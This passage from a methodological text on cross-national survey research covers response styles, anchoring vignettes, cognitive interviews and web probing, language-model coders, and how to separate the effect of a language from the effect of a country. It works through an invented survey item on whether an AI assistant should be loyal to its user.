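Translators therefore have reason to treat the labels as a set and to prefer phrases that people really say. Copying the English word for word can produce phrases like *lehne ein bisschen ab* for "disagree a little", which Mohler and colleagues call artificial German. Smith recommends scales with matching options on both sides of an explicit middle, because people agree on where the middle is. Such scales also let an analyst add up the options on each side. In one of his hypothetical cases, two populations have identical attitudes, but one scale has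 "completely agree" at the top and the other has "strongly agree". The end options attract 17.5% of answers in one population and 40% in the other, while the share who agree at all is 55% in both.

### Agreeing, extremes and the middle

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is the habit of choosing the end options, and midpoint responding is the habit of choosing the middle one. Survey researchers call these three habits response styles.

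To measure acquiescence, researchers pair a statement with its opposite. Suppose the polling team adds the item "An AI assistant should stay neutral between the person using it and everyone else". On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages for two exact opposites should add up to 6. In these invented results, Country A averages 3.9 on the loyalty item and 2.5 on the neutrality item, which add up to 6.4, so a habit of agreeing seems to raise each average by 0.2. Country B averages 3.3 and 2.7, which add up to 6. Without the habit, Country A's average for loyalty would be 3.7, and the gap between the countries would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4.

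The calculation assumes that the two statements are exact opposites in both languages. If the neutrality item sounds more reasonable in Country A's language, the sum will also exceed 6, and the team will mistake a difference in wording for a habit of agreeing. Researchers get better results from many pairs on different subjects, because the effects of wording then mostly cancel out.

Researchers detect extreme responding by counting how often a person chooses the end or middle options across many unrelated items. Reversed items do not reveal it, because someone who ticks 5 for loyalty and 1 for neutrality is being consistent. Extreme responding can have a large effect on averages. In another invented case, 60% of people in each of two countries favour loyalty, 20% are against it and 20% tick the midpoint, 3. The average is 3.4 in the first country, where everyone with an opinion ticks 4 or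 2, and 3.8 in the second, where they all tick 5 or 1.

The size of these habits in real surveys is harder to estimate because it depends on the items, the labels and the number of options. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures? (2017)* reports that countries differed less when people answered a questionnaire in English than when they answered in their native languages, and that the gap shrank less with seven options than with five. The paper treats the smaller differences in English as a loss, because English may hide real differences. However, some of the differences in the native-language versions may have come from the translated labels.

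The language of the survey can also affect answers within one country. *The Anchor Contraction Effect* mentions a 2001 American survey in which Hispanic respondents, many of them not native speakers of English, expressed more worry than others about new terrorist attacks. They may have been more worried, or English words for strong feelings may have seemed weaker to them.

Another habit is giving the answer that other people will approve of. Behr and colleagues note evidence that this habit varies across cultures. It could easily affect the loyalty item, since loyalty is considered a virtue in most places. Reversed items do little to prevent this, because a person can give the admired answer to both versions.

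Respondents also react to the order of the options. Krebs and Bachner gave German and Israeli students scales running from "agree" to "disagree" or the reverse. *Comparative Survey Analysis* (2018), a special issue of the journal *methods, data, analyses*, reports that the order clearly affected answers, but in much the same way in German and Hebrew, even though Hebrew is read from right to left. The participants were all students, and the experiment did not cover Arabic, which is also read from right to left. Still, the result suggests that a team should worry less about reading direction than about using the same order everywhere. Behr and colleagues similarly argue that a flaw shared by all countries does less damage to a comparison than one that a single national team has corrected on its own.

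### Yes and no after a negative question

Even a yes/no question can be hard to compare across languages, because the words for "yes" and "no" do not work the same way in all of them. Asked "Should an AI assistant not be loyal to the person using it?", a Japanese speaker who thinks it should not be loyal can answer *hai*, usually translated as "yes", to confirm the negative. An English speaker with the same opinion would more often say "no". A German speaker who wants a loyal assistant can reject the negative with *doch*, and a French speaker can do so with *si*, but English has no such word. A survey that counts every "yes" as support for loyalty would wrongly count the Japanese speaker as a supporter.

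Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, summarise the linguistic research on these systems. The boundaries are not neat. The rule for *hai* applies to neutral negative questions, and Japanese grammars distinguish these from questions that expect a positive reply. In English, someone who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". A good translation can't repair this, because the English question was already ambiguous. (AI models have yes/no habits of their own, which vary by model and language.)

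The easiest solution is to remove the negative. If a question must offer two opposed positions, the team can write each as a full statement, such as "An AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it" and "An AI assistant should stay neutral between that person and everyone else". Respondents then choose a statement, so nobody has to interpret a "yes".

On an agree/disagree scale, a person who wants loyalty has to disagree with "An AI assistant should not be loyal", which is a double negative in any language. Negative labels also cause problems. When Smith's American respondents rated phrases on a scale from unimportant to important, they disagreed most about where to put those containing "not important". A reversed item should therefore state an opposite view in positive terms, as the neutrality item does.

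### What the remedies cost

When half the items in a scale are worded in the opposite direction from the rest, averaging them largely cancels acquiescence. This balanced wording does not correct for extreme responding, and it requires opposites that work in every language. Reversed items also confuse respondents more in some cultures than in others, so balancing a scale can create a new difference between cultures while removing the one caused by acquiescence.

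Ranking and forced-choice questions have no agreement scale, so respondents can't agree with everything or tick only the ends. These formats also lose information about how much people care. Someone who wants an assistant to be loyal, keep secrets and take the user's side can rank the three in the same order as someone who wants none of them. For the loyalty scale, a choice between loyalty and neutrality would be more useful than a ranking of the three items. Long lists are hard to rank, so it is better to ask for only the top two or three.

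Smith suggests combining the options on each side of the scale, which protects a comparison against extreme responding and uneven end labels. In the invented case with averages of 3.4 and 3.8, 60% favoured loyalty in both countries. But combining the options discards the difference between mild and strong support, and it does not correct for acquiescence or a preference for the middle.

Labelling every option tells respondents what each one means but gives translators more phrases to match. Labelling only the ends leaves fewer phrases to match, though the numbers between them also carry meaning. Smith lists as an open question whether scales labelled only at the ends would be more equivalent across languages.

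Researchers can correct for answering habits after collecting the data, commonly by subtracting each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. If the questionnaire contains only the three loyalty items, this removes the attitude along with the habit, because a person who strongly supports all three gets the same corrected scores as a person who opposes all three. The correction needs a broad set of unrelated items, which take up interview time. Without them, a habit that raises some answers by a constant amount can still appear in later tests as a difference in intercepts, but a translation that makes an item sound more appealing can produce the same difference.

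### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everybody reads about the same person, so differences in how they rate that person should show differences in how they use the scale.

The best-known demonstration is by King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican provinces how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China.

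The same respondents then rated how much say five invented people had, all of them without clean drinking water. Alison, at the top, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders have decided that industrial development comes first. Moses, at the bottom, suffers in silence, can't vote and believes that nobody in government cares. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

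The simpler of King and colleagues' two corrections replaces each person's answer with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. With one vignette there are three positions (below, equal and above), and each further vignette adds two, so J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions. After this recoding, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

The second way is a statistical model, which assumes that each respondent perceives a level of say on a continuous scale and chooses option *k* if that level lies between the thresholds τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. An ordinary model uses the same thresholds for everyone. Under that model, the Chinese came out 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans, after adjusting for age, sex and education. The new model used the vignettes to estimate separate thresholds, and the Chinese came out 0.36 standard deviations below. The difference in how people used the options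 therefore shifted the comparison by about one standard deviation, enough to reverse the result. The Chinese threshold between "no say" and "little say" was much lower, so Chinese respondents chose "little say" for levels that Mexicans would have called "no say".

Both corrections assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means people use the answer options the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for instance, people who feel inferior demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of the same thing in each description, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought about influence through elections and others through personal connections.

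The second failure is a real possibility in this study because four of the five vignettes mention elections or voting, with which Chinese respondents had much less experience. King and colleagues say they measured only the electoral side of political influence, so their result does not show that Chinese citizens had less influence by other routes.

One check on equivalence is whether respondents put the vignettes in the expected order. The model's estimates for the five vignettes were in that order, from Alison down to Moses. This evidence is helpful but limited, because if everyone in one country saw all five people as slightly more powerful, the order would stay the same and the correction would be wrong.

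A better test needs an outside measure, and King and colleagues had one for eyesight. They asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave a random half of them an eye chart test. The chart showed clearly worse vision in China. The uncorrected answers showed almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations), while the corrected ones showed worse vision in China by 0.46. The chart uses a different scale, so it confirms the direction of the correction but not its size. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* later introduced methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, which can also reduce the cost of a survey. Nobody has a comparable independent measure for values, such as how much loyalty a person wants from an AI assistant.

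Vignettes also need translating and pretesting. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even think of doing this must be peculiar or mentally ill. The researchers typically used five to seven vignettes per question but found that two or three well-chosen ones bring most of the benefit. A team that uses the statistical model can save money by giving the vignettes to only a random part of the sample.

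### A correction for the loyalty item

Suppose the polling team writes two vignettes. Omar thinks an AI assistant should help whoever is in the right, even against its user. Lena thinks it should put its user first unless someone would get hurt. Respondents say how much they agree that an AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it, and then how much Omar and Lena would agree.

| Invented respondent | Own answer | Rating of Omar | Rating of Lena | Corrected position |
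|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 (between Omar and Lena) |
| Country B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 (level with Lena) |

The corrected positions run from 1 (below Omar) to 5 (above Lena). The respondent in Country A gave the higher answer but also rated Omar and Lena higher, and wants less loyalty than Lena does. The respondent in Country B wants as much as Lena. King and colleagues also give a simplified formula that treats the answers as points on a continuous scale. It subtracts the lower vignette's rating from the person's own answer, then divides by the difference between the two vignettes' ratings. This gives (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5 in Country A and (3 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1 in Country B.

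Many real answers would be harder to interpret. Someone who gives 4 to Omar, to Lena and to their own view could be at position 2, 3 or 4, and a five-point scale often produces such ties. Response consistency is also a stronger assumption here than for eyesight, because respondents have to guess how an invented person would answer a question about values.

The method corrects for differences in how people use the answer options, but it assumes that they understand the statement in the same way. If "loyal" makes people in Country B think of a servant, they will judge both Lena's view and their own against a different idea from the intended one, and recoding their answers will not correct for that.

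## Checking what respondents understood

The polling team has to ask people in Country B to find out whether they still think of a servant when they read the loyalty item. It can interview a few people at length in each language (cognitive interviewing) or put short open questions to hundreds of people in an online survey (web probing). Cross-national surveys do less of this than one might expect. In their 2016 guidelines, Behr and colleagues note that even the European Social Survey interviews people about draft questions in only some of its countries, and that survey teams often have no time to retest questions after revising them.

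### Interviewing a few people in each language

The European Social Survey first used cognitive interviews to develop its questionnaire in 2008, and its procedure is still a good model. *Identifying Sources of Error in Cross-national Questionnaires* (Fitzgerald, Widdop and colleagues, 2011) describes 90 interviews about questions on age and welfare, conducted in Bulgaria, Germany, Great Britain, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland. The national teams followed common rules for recruiting, translating, interviewing and analysing. Each team sought both men and women, people from three age groups, and people who had left education early or late. The teams aimed for at least ten interviews per country and completed between 8 (Portugal) and 29 (Great Britain).

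An interviewer can ask people to think aloud while they answer, or can ask follow-up questions, known as probes. The teams chose probes because they mainly wanted to know how people understood the wording. Interviewers received a statement of what each question should measure and a list of points to explore, rather than a script. They began with "How did you come up with that answer?" and only then asked what a particular term meant to the respondent. Starting with a general question makes interviewers less likely to suggest an interpretation, and unscripted probes don't need to be translated. This approach depends on skilled interviewers, so those with little experience first practised in front of an expert who gave them feedback.

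The interviewers worked in the local language, recorded the conversations and summarised them in English in a shared grid, with a row for each respondent and a column for each issue. The teams interpreted the grid together, and each country's team then confirmed that the findings matched its interviews. Supervision was the weak point, because the coordinators did not speak the other five languages and had to judge the interviewing from the English summaries. It would have helped to have a second native speaker check a few recordings in each language.

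Ten interviews are usually enough to find a common misunderstanding. If one person in four misreads a word, the chance that ten interviews include at least one such person is about 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The chance falls to 65% if one person in ten misreads the word, and to 40% if one in twenty does. These figures assume random recruitment and an interviewer who never misses a misreading, so the real chances are probably lower. But ten interviews are too few to estimate how common a misunderstanding is. If three people out of ten have it in one country and one out of ten in another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

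### Faults and their repairs

Once the interviews find a problem, the team has to decide who should fix it. Fitzgerald and colleagues sort problems by cause, using a scheme that the European Social Survey developed from problems in its earlier questionnaires.

| Fault | Where it appears | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor source question | The source language and usually the others | Asked about the status of people aged 15–29, respondents thought mostly of the youngest | Change the source question, here to "people in their 20s" |
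| Translator's error | Only the affected translation | The Portuguese version of "income tax authorities" left out "income" | Correct that translation and warn other translators |
| Source wording that is hard to translate | One or more translations, occasionally the source | "Moral" as a description of people | Change the source question and add notes for translators |
| Concept that does not travel | Some countries, less often the source country | Choosing a "GP" where no such family doctor exists | Find a question that works everywhere, or stop asking the same question in every country |

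The "moral" item asked how likely it was that other people saw those aged 15 to 30 as moral. The German team thought the direct translation was unsuitable for describing people, so they used *anständig* ("respectable"). German respondents talked about good manners and obeying rules, but not about knowing right from wrong, which respondents in the other countries did mention. The researchers attributed this omission to the English question, not to a translator's mistake. Expert reviewers had warned that "moral" would be hard to translate and was an awkward way to describe people. The final question asked about "high moral standards", with a note explaining what these covered.

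Some faults are hard to assign to a row. People in all six countries had trouble choosing between three ways of taxing high and low earners, which suggested a poor source question. But many respondents thought they needed to know how their own tax system worked, and this was a bigger obstacle in Spain and Switzerland, so the researchers decided the question also had a cultural problem. They rewrote it around two people, one earning twice as much as the other, so that respondents could answer without knowing the system. Fitzgerald and colleagues fitted nearly every fault into the scheme, but they admit this is not surprising because the scheme came from the same survey.

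### Refugees and the word "now"

Some faults affect a group that a general pretest might miss. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey that includes refugees, planned to use the revised Human Values Scale in 2025. In summer 2024 a survey agency tested it on 21 people aged 18 to 66, in Arabic, German and Russian. Sommer and colleagues report that most understood the items and could answer them. But Ukrainian refugees asked the interviewers whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were now. Several said that their personalities had changed. They were particularly unsure about the items on security, enjoying life and making their own decisions. One said that traditions did not matter at the moment because "we live in a foreign culture".

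A low score for tradition from such a person could mean that tradition had never mattered to them, or that it had no place in their life in exile. The researchers added "now" to the end of the introduction, so that it asks "how much each person is or is not like you now". The European Social Survey adopted the same wording. All respondents now have the same period in mind, but the scale may also record values that displacement has changed only temporarily. Anyone comparing Ukrainians in Germany with Ukrainians at home should allow for that.

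It was also unclear which state was meant in the item about a strong state that can defend its citizens. The researchers added a note telling translators that "state" meant the country where the respondent lives. Respondents don't see these notes, so a refugee could still answer about Ukraine. Twenty-one interviews, spread over three languages and several groups, are too few to show how many would.

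### Asking hundreds of people online

In web probing, respondents answer a normal survey question and then see an open question on the next screen. They may be asked what a term means to them, why they chose their answer, or what they had in mind, such as which migrants they were thinking of when they answered a question about migrants.

The study of civil disobedience, in which North Americans thought more often of violence, shows how much such probes can explain. For *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, Behr, Braun and colleagues (2014) questioned 3,695 people from online panels in six countries. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how important it is that citizens may engage in civil disobedience when they oppose government action. A random half then wrote what they associated with the phrase, and the other half explained their rating. Coders sorted the answers into categories.

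| Country or region | Average rating | Associated the phrase with violence or destruction | Gave unresponsive politicians as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4.3 | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| United States | 4.5 | 21.4% | 4.2% |
| Denmark | 4.5 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Spain | 5.2 | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| Western Germany | 5.5 | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Eastern Germany | 5.5 | 5.4% | 18.0% |
| Hungary | 5.9 | 2.5% | 14.8% |

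Danes gave ratings as low as the Americans did, but few of them thought of violence, so the misunderstanding can't explain the low Danish average. That average may have more to do with satisfaction with politicians.

Even for North America, the association with violence explains only part of the gap. People who mentioned violence gave ratings about 1.6 points lower than otherwise similar people who did not, but too few people mentioned it to move the national averages very far. When Behr and colleagues allowed for what people associated with the phrase, the gap between Hungary and the United States shrank only from 1.3 points to 1.1. In the other half of the sample, allowing for the reasons people gave reduced the gap from 1.5 points to 1.1.

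Web probing is less thorough than an interview because nobody can follow up a vague reply. About a quarter of respondents wrote nothing usable, and others gave an opinion when the probe had asked for a meaning. Only 24 of more than 1,800 answers contained definitions copied from the internet. A more basic limitation of both methods is that people may be justifying their answer afterwards instead of describing how they arrived at it.

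### When probes explain a failed test

Statistical tests can show that an item works differently across countries, but not why. In *Searching for Equivalence*, Meitinger (2016) used web probing to look for the reasons. She started with three items from the International Social Survey Programme, which ask how proud people are of their country's democracy, its social security system and its fair and equal treatment of all groups. In the 2013 data for Germany, Great Britain, Mexico, Spain and the United States, these items failed the test that researchers usually require before they compare averages. The social security item appeared to contribute most to this failure.

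Meitinger then ran a web survey of 2,685 people in the same countries, in which about 100 people per country received a probe on social security. Of the Americans who gave a usable answer, 68% mentioned retirement benefits, which the Social Security Administration pays in the United States. In Spain, 72% mentioned health care, since many Spaniards use *seguridad social* to mean the health system. The German translation, *sozialstaatliche Leistungen*, covers benefits of all kinds, and Germans listed a wide range. In Mexico, 39% thought the question was about security rather than benefits and wrote about crime, drug trafficking and police brutality.

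Only 2.3% of Mexicans left this question unanswered in the 2013 survey, so they showed no sign of finding it difficult. Survey researchers call it a silent misinterpretation when respondents misunderstand a question but answer it anyway. The misinterpretation also explained why Mexican answers about democracy and social security were more closely related than they should have been. The probes showed that some Mexicans were thinking of crime when they answered both questions.

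Probing can also remove doubts about an item. In the United States, the item on fair treatment appeared from the statistics to partly measure nationalism. If it did, some Americans should have mentioned concerns about the treatment of the majority, but only one did, so Meitinger left her model unchanged. In response to the democracy item, Mexicans and Spaniards wrote far more than others about the failings of their politicians. Meitinger did not object to this, since they were judging their democracy, as the question intended. The item would have been flawed if some people had given low ratings because they preferred authoritarian rule, but nobody gave that reason.

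People in different countries will nearly always have different things in mind when they answer the same question, and often they should, because they live in different places. Researchers therefore need to decide which interpretations are acceptable, preferably before they read the answers. Otherwise they could too easily dismiss the answers of Mexican respondents, for example, as misunderstandings.

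Meitinger's explanation of the failed test is convincing but incomplete. The Mexican figure comes from 96 answers, so it could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. More importantly, the three items still failed the test when she let the social security item differ freely between countries, so the misreadings were probably not the only problem.

### AI interviewers and coders

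Interviewing in several languages, translating the answers and coding them by hand takes a lot of time and money, which is one reason survey researchers do so little of it. Language models can now do some of the work.

Language models can provide a cheap first check of questions before anyone interviews a respondent. In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), researchers gave a model 20 questions with planted faults. The model did best when instructed to simulate a cognitive interview, finding 75% of the faults with few false alarms. However, researchers can only plant faults they already know about, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar ones. A simulated interview might suggest that a word sounds servile in Country B, but only people there can confirm that it does.

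Chatbots can also question real respondents, which gives web probing the follow-up questions it normally lacks. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked respondents to elaborate and coded their replies during the survey. The answers were more detailed and informative, though respondents found the experience slightly worse. Anthropic already uses AI interviewers to ask the public, in many languages, about AI. In *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, the research organisation NORC warns that too much probing early in a survey may make people drop out. It suggests placing probes in the middle or at the end and piloting them question by question. A multilingual study should also compare dropout between languages, because if more people drop out in one language, the remaining samples may no longer be comparable.

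The evidence on coding by language models is mixed. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-5 with human coders who worked out their own categories from the answers. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement, the humans scored 0.68 with one another and 0.61 with the model, so replacing one human coder with GPT-5 would have made little difference. Results were worse in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), where three older models sorted German answers into categories fixed in advance. The models had difficulty with categories for empty or meaningless replies, and the paper warns that coding by a model could produce very different results from human coding.

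That weakness matters for comparisons between countries. When Behr and colleagues asked people to explain their rating of civil disobedience, 21% of Hungarians and 31% of Americans gave no usable answer. A model that assigned such replies to a real category would distort the American results more than the Hungarian ones.

Neither coding study shows how well a model would handle Hungarian or Arabic, and the German one suggests that performance may depend on the language. In the civil disobedience study, where coders double-checked 10% of the answers, agreement between human coders on the meaning of the phrase also varied by country, from 79% to 88%. A team that uses a model should have people code a sample in every language and report agreement for each language separately, because an average could hide poor performance in one of them.

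### Probes for the loyalty item

After its review meeting, the polling team had two points to check in Country B, where the item now reads "An AI assistant should stand faithfully by the person using it". The interviewer could first ask how the respondent chose an answer, and then ask "What would an assistant do if it stood faithfully by someone?" and "Did you have a particular situation in mind?" Neither follow-up question mentions servants or companies, so a respondent who brings them up does so unprompted. Some invented replies show what to listen for.

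| Invented respondent | Answer (1–5) | Explanation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | "It shouldn't work for the company behind my back." | Understands the item as intended and agrees |
| Country B | 2 | "I don't want a slave. It should protect me from the company, of course, but not obey me." | Thinks of obedience, and would agree with the intended meaning |
| Country B | 2 | "If I'm cheating somebody, it should help them and not me." | Understands the item as intended and disagrees |

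The two people in Country B would look the same in the survey data, but only the second really disagrees with the respondent in Country A.

The interviewer could also ask whether standing faithfully by someone differs from taking their side. If people in Country B see no difference but people in Country A do, the team should reword one of the two items, because respondents in Country B would be answering the same question twice.

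Suppose several respondents interviewed in Country B mention slaves or obedience, and the team adds a web probe to find out how common such replies are. In these invented results, 30% of respondents in Country B describe obedience, and they rate the item 2.2 on average. The other 70% average 3.8, so the country's overall average is 3.3. Hardly anyone in Country A mentions obedience, and the average there is 3.9. Among people who understood the item as intended, the gap between the countries would be 0.1 points instead of 0.6.

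Publishing the smaller gap as the true one would be risky. Some people may have described loyalty as slavery because they dislike the idea of a loyal assistant, and leaving them out would remove real opponents from Country B's average. The team would do better to fix the wording. If only people in Country B think of obedience, a new translation may be enough. But the designers had in mind the company behind the assistant, and if the interviews also show that few people in Country A think of it, the source question is at fault. The team could reword it to say that an assistant should put its user's interests before those of the company that made it. This question would be narrower, and the team would have to translate it again and hold new interviews in both countries.

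## Separating the effect of language from the effect of country

Suppose the polling team rewords the loyalty item, pretests it again and runs the full survey, and that Country A averages 3.8 and Country B averages 3.2. The team has used interviews to fix the misunderstandings it knew about, but everyone in Country A answered in one language and everyone in Country B in another. The 0.6-point gap is therefore the sum of a country effect and a language effect, and the team can't work out the size of each from the gap alone. Surveying more countries would not help if each used a different language.

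To separate the effect of language from the effect of country, a survey team needs a comparison in which only one of them changes. It can randomly assign bilinguals to a language, compare countries that share a language, compare language groups within one country, or give two translations to random halves of a sample. It has to choose the comparison before fieldwork so that it can recruit any bilinguals, prepare the extra questionnaires and record which version each person answers.

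### Bilinguals assigned at random to a language

Suppose the team finds 600 people in Country A who speak both languages, and randomly assigns half to each questionnaire. Those who answer in A's language average 3.75, and those who answer in B's average 3.45. The two halves are alike apart from chance, so the 0.3-point difference comes from the language of the questionnaire. If B's language lowers answers by the same amount in Country B, about 0.3 of the 0.6-point gap is due to language and the rest is due to country.

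That estimate is imprecise even if it carries over to Country B. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.1, the difference between two groups of 300 has a margin of error of about 0.18 points. Language could then account for anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the gap.

Effects of roughly this size occur in real surveys. In *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, Rhee and Yang (2023) gave 1,549 people in Kenya the same online questionnaire, randomly assigning half to English and half to Swahili, the country's two official languages. Those who answered in English scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on questions about political facts, such as the name of the interior minister. They also reported more voting and more attendance at meetings, by 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations, but less participation in protests. Kenya's laws and leading newspapers are mostly in English, while Swahili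 is the language of the marketplace, so Rhee and Yang think that English brings formal politics to mind. But because the groups were random, they should have voted about equally often, so at least one version must have produced inaccurate reports.

Part of the effect may come from who was left in the sample, because Rhee and Yang dropped people who did not finish the survey or who failed a simple knowledge check. If people with weak English gave up more often on the English version, that dropout alone would have left the English group better informed than the Swahili group. Researchers who run such an experiment should report dropout for each language and keep as many of the people they assigned in the analysis as they can.

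Language can also change answers about values. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, Pérez and Tavits assigned an interview language to 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian and Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian expressed more liberal attitudes. They also found, in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, that Estonian-Russian bilinguals were more supportive of policies with long-term benefits when they answered in Estonian. They attribute the first result to grammatical gender and the second to the future tense, both of which Russian has and Estonian lacks.

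The experiments show that the interview language mattered, but they are weaker evidence about grammar. Changing the language also changed the translation of the questions and whatever respondents associated with its speakers, Estonian or Russian. Pérez and Tavits's own *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018) reports an effect that depends on such associations, in which bilinguals interviewed in a minority language gave ethnic divisions more weight when they judged politics. Randomly assigning bilinguals to a language therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes with it, and the researchers need other evidence to find out which part matters.

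### Answering in a second language

For most bilinguals in Country A, B's language is a second language, and people may answer differently in any second language. The best-known evidence comes from the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man into its path. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people who read such dilemmas in a foreign language were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They called these choices utilitarian and argued that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction against killing.

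Later work supports the effect, but mainly for dilemmas of this kind. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly. It was smaller for less direct harm (0.11) and everyday moral judgments (0.12), and neither of these effects was statistically reliable. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes even the effect for direct harm as very small. In *Not all bilinguals are the same*, Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas in their own meta-analysis and found that people more proficient in the foreign language made fewer utilitarian choices.

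The loyalty item is closer to an everyday judgment than to the footbridge dilemma, so one might expect a shift of about 0.13 points (0.12 × 1.1). This could be too low, because surveys use rating scales. In the dilemmas about less direct harm, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 standard deviations in studies that used rating scales, but only 0.05 in those that offered two options. An effect of 0.27 would be 0.3 points on the loyalty scale, the whole difference between the two groups of bilinguals. Nobody knows which way a second language would shift answers about loyalty, because researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language weakened people's emotions, but that this did not explain the change in their judgments. They suggest that people have less access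 in a foreign language to the social and moral norms they have learned. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* argues that people reason with more effort and fewer means of expression.

Researchers can separate the effect of using a second language from the effect of a particular language by testing native speakers of two languages, each in the other language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making (2026)* describes a study by Costa and colleagues in which half the participants were native Spanish speakers using English and half were native English speakers using Spanish. Both groups changed in the same direction, so neither English nor Spanish in particular could be the cause.

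A study that tests native speakers of only one language can't separate the effect of using a second language from a difference in translation. In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) told 103 Tanzanians about a man who sacrificed one person to save five, either in their native Chagga or in Swahili. Those who heard the story in Swahili rated him 1.15 points more moral on a 10-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.65. The result extends the research to people who learned their second language informally instead of at school. But all the participants were native Chagga speakers, and one interpreter translated the stories without an independent check, so a milder phrase in the Swahili version could also explain the higher ratings.

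For the loyalty item, the team could test bilinguals in both countries. These averages are invented too.

| Bilinguals living in | Answering in A's language | Answering in B's language |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Country B | 3.45 | 3.25 |

Let *w* be the effect of answering in B's language instead of A's, and *s* the effect of answering in a second language instead of a first. For people in Country A, switching to B's language adds both effects, so *w* + *s* = 3.45 − 3.75 = −0.30. For people in Country B, switching to A's language removes the effect of B's language but adds the effect of using a second language, so *s* − *w* = 3.45 − 3.25 = 0.20. Adding the two equations gives 2*s* = −0.10, so *s* = −0.05 and *w* = −0.25. B's language accounts for 0.25 points of the 0.6-point gap rather than 0.3.

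This calculation assumes that a second language has the same effect in both countries. The effect may differ if people in Country A learned B's language from their grandparents while people in Country B learned A's at school.

### How far bilinguals can stand in for everyone else

Bilinguals are often younger, better educated or more travelled than their neighbours, or come from migrant families. In the invented example, Country A's bilinguals average 3.75 in their own language, close to the national average of 3.8, so their views on loyalty seem fairly typical. But their reaction to B's language may still be unusual. Someone who learned B's word for "loyal" from a dictionary may think of A's word instead and miss an association with servants that is obvious to people who grew up in Country B. The experiment would then understate how much the translation distorts answers.

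Bilinguals who grew up speaking B's language at home are more likely to notice the association, but they may also have absorbed more of B's culture. The team should therefore ask bilinguals how they learned their second language and how often they use it, and check whether the effect varies with their answers. Self-rated fluency is a weaker guide because people have different standards for calling themselves fluent.

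### Countries that share a language, and languages that share a country

Comparing countries that share a language does not require bilingual respondents. If two such countries use the same questionnaire and their averages differ, translation cannot be the reason. People may still use the same words differently, as the students in Hong Kong and Beijing did with *bu daode*.

In *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010) estimated how much damage translation does by comparing pairs of populations that share a language, such as Britain and Ireland or Germany and Austria, with pairs that don't. They used answers to the European Social Survey's old 21-item Human Values Scale from ten countries or parts of countries, with about 17,000 people in each of two rounds. For each pair, they tested statistically whether the items worked similarly enough to compare averages.

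| Result of the test | Pairs sharing a language (16) | Pairs with different languages (30) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one value not comparable | 50% | 73% |
| At least two values not comparable | 13% | 33% |
| Three or more values not comparable | 0% | 20% |

Values were less often comparable across languages than within one, even though the European Social Survey translates its questionnaires with great care. But half the pairs that shared a language also had a problem with at least one value, so translation is only part of the difficulty. The English- and Dutch-speaking pairs were comparable on every value in both rounds, so all eight failures were among the 12 tests of French- and German-speaking pairs.

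The evidence for an effect of translation is only suggestive. The 16 tests cover only eight pairs, each tested in two rounds, and the same countries appear in several pairs. With so few cases, a difference between 50% and 73% could be due to chance. Countries that share a language also tend to share history, television and borders, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer caution that they could not control for this. They cite an earlier study of a multinational company's employees in which answers about the workplace were comparable across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but not across groups of countries with different languages. Those four countries are far apart, so geographic closeness is a less likely explanation, but they still share much of their culture and the employees all worked for one company.

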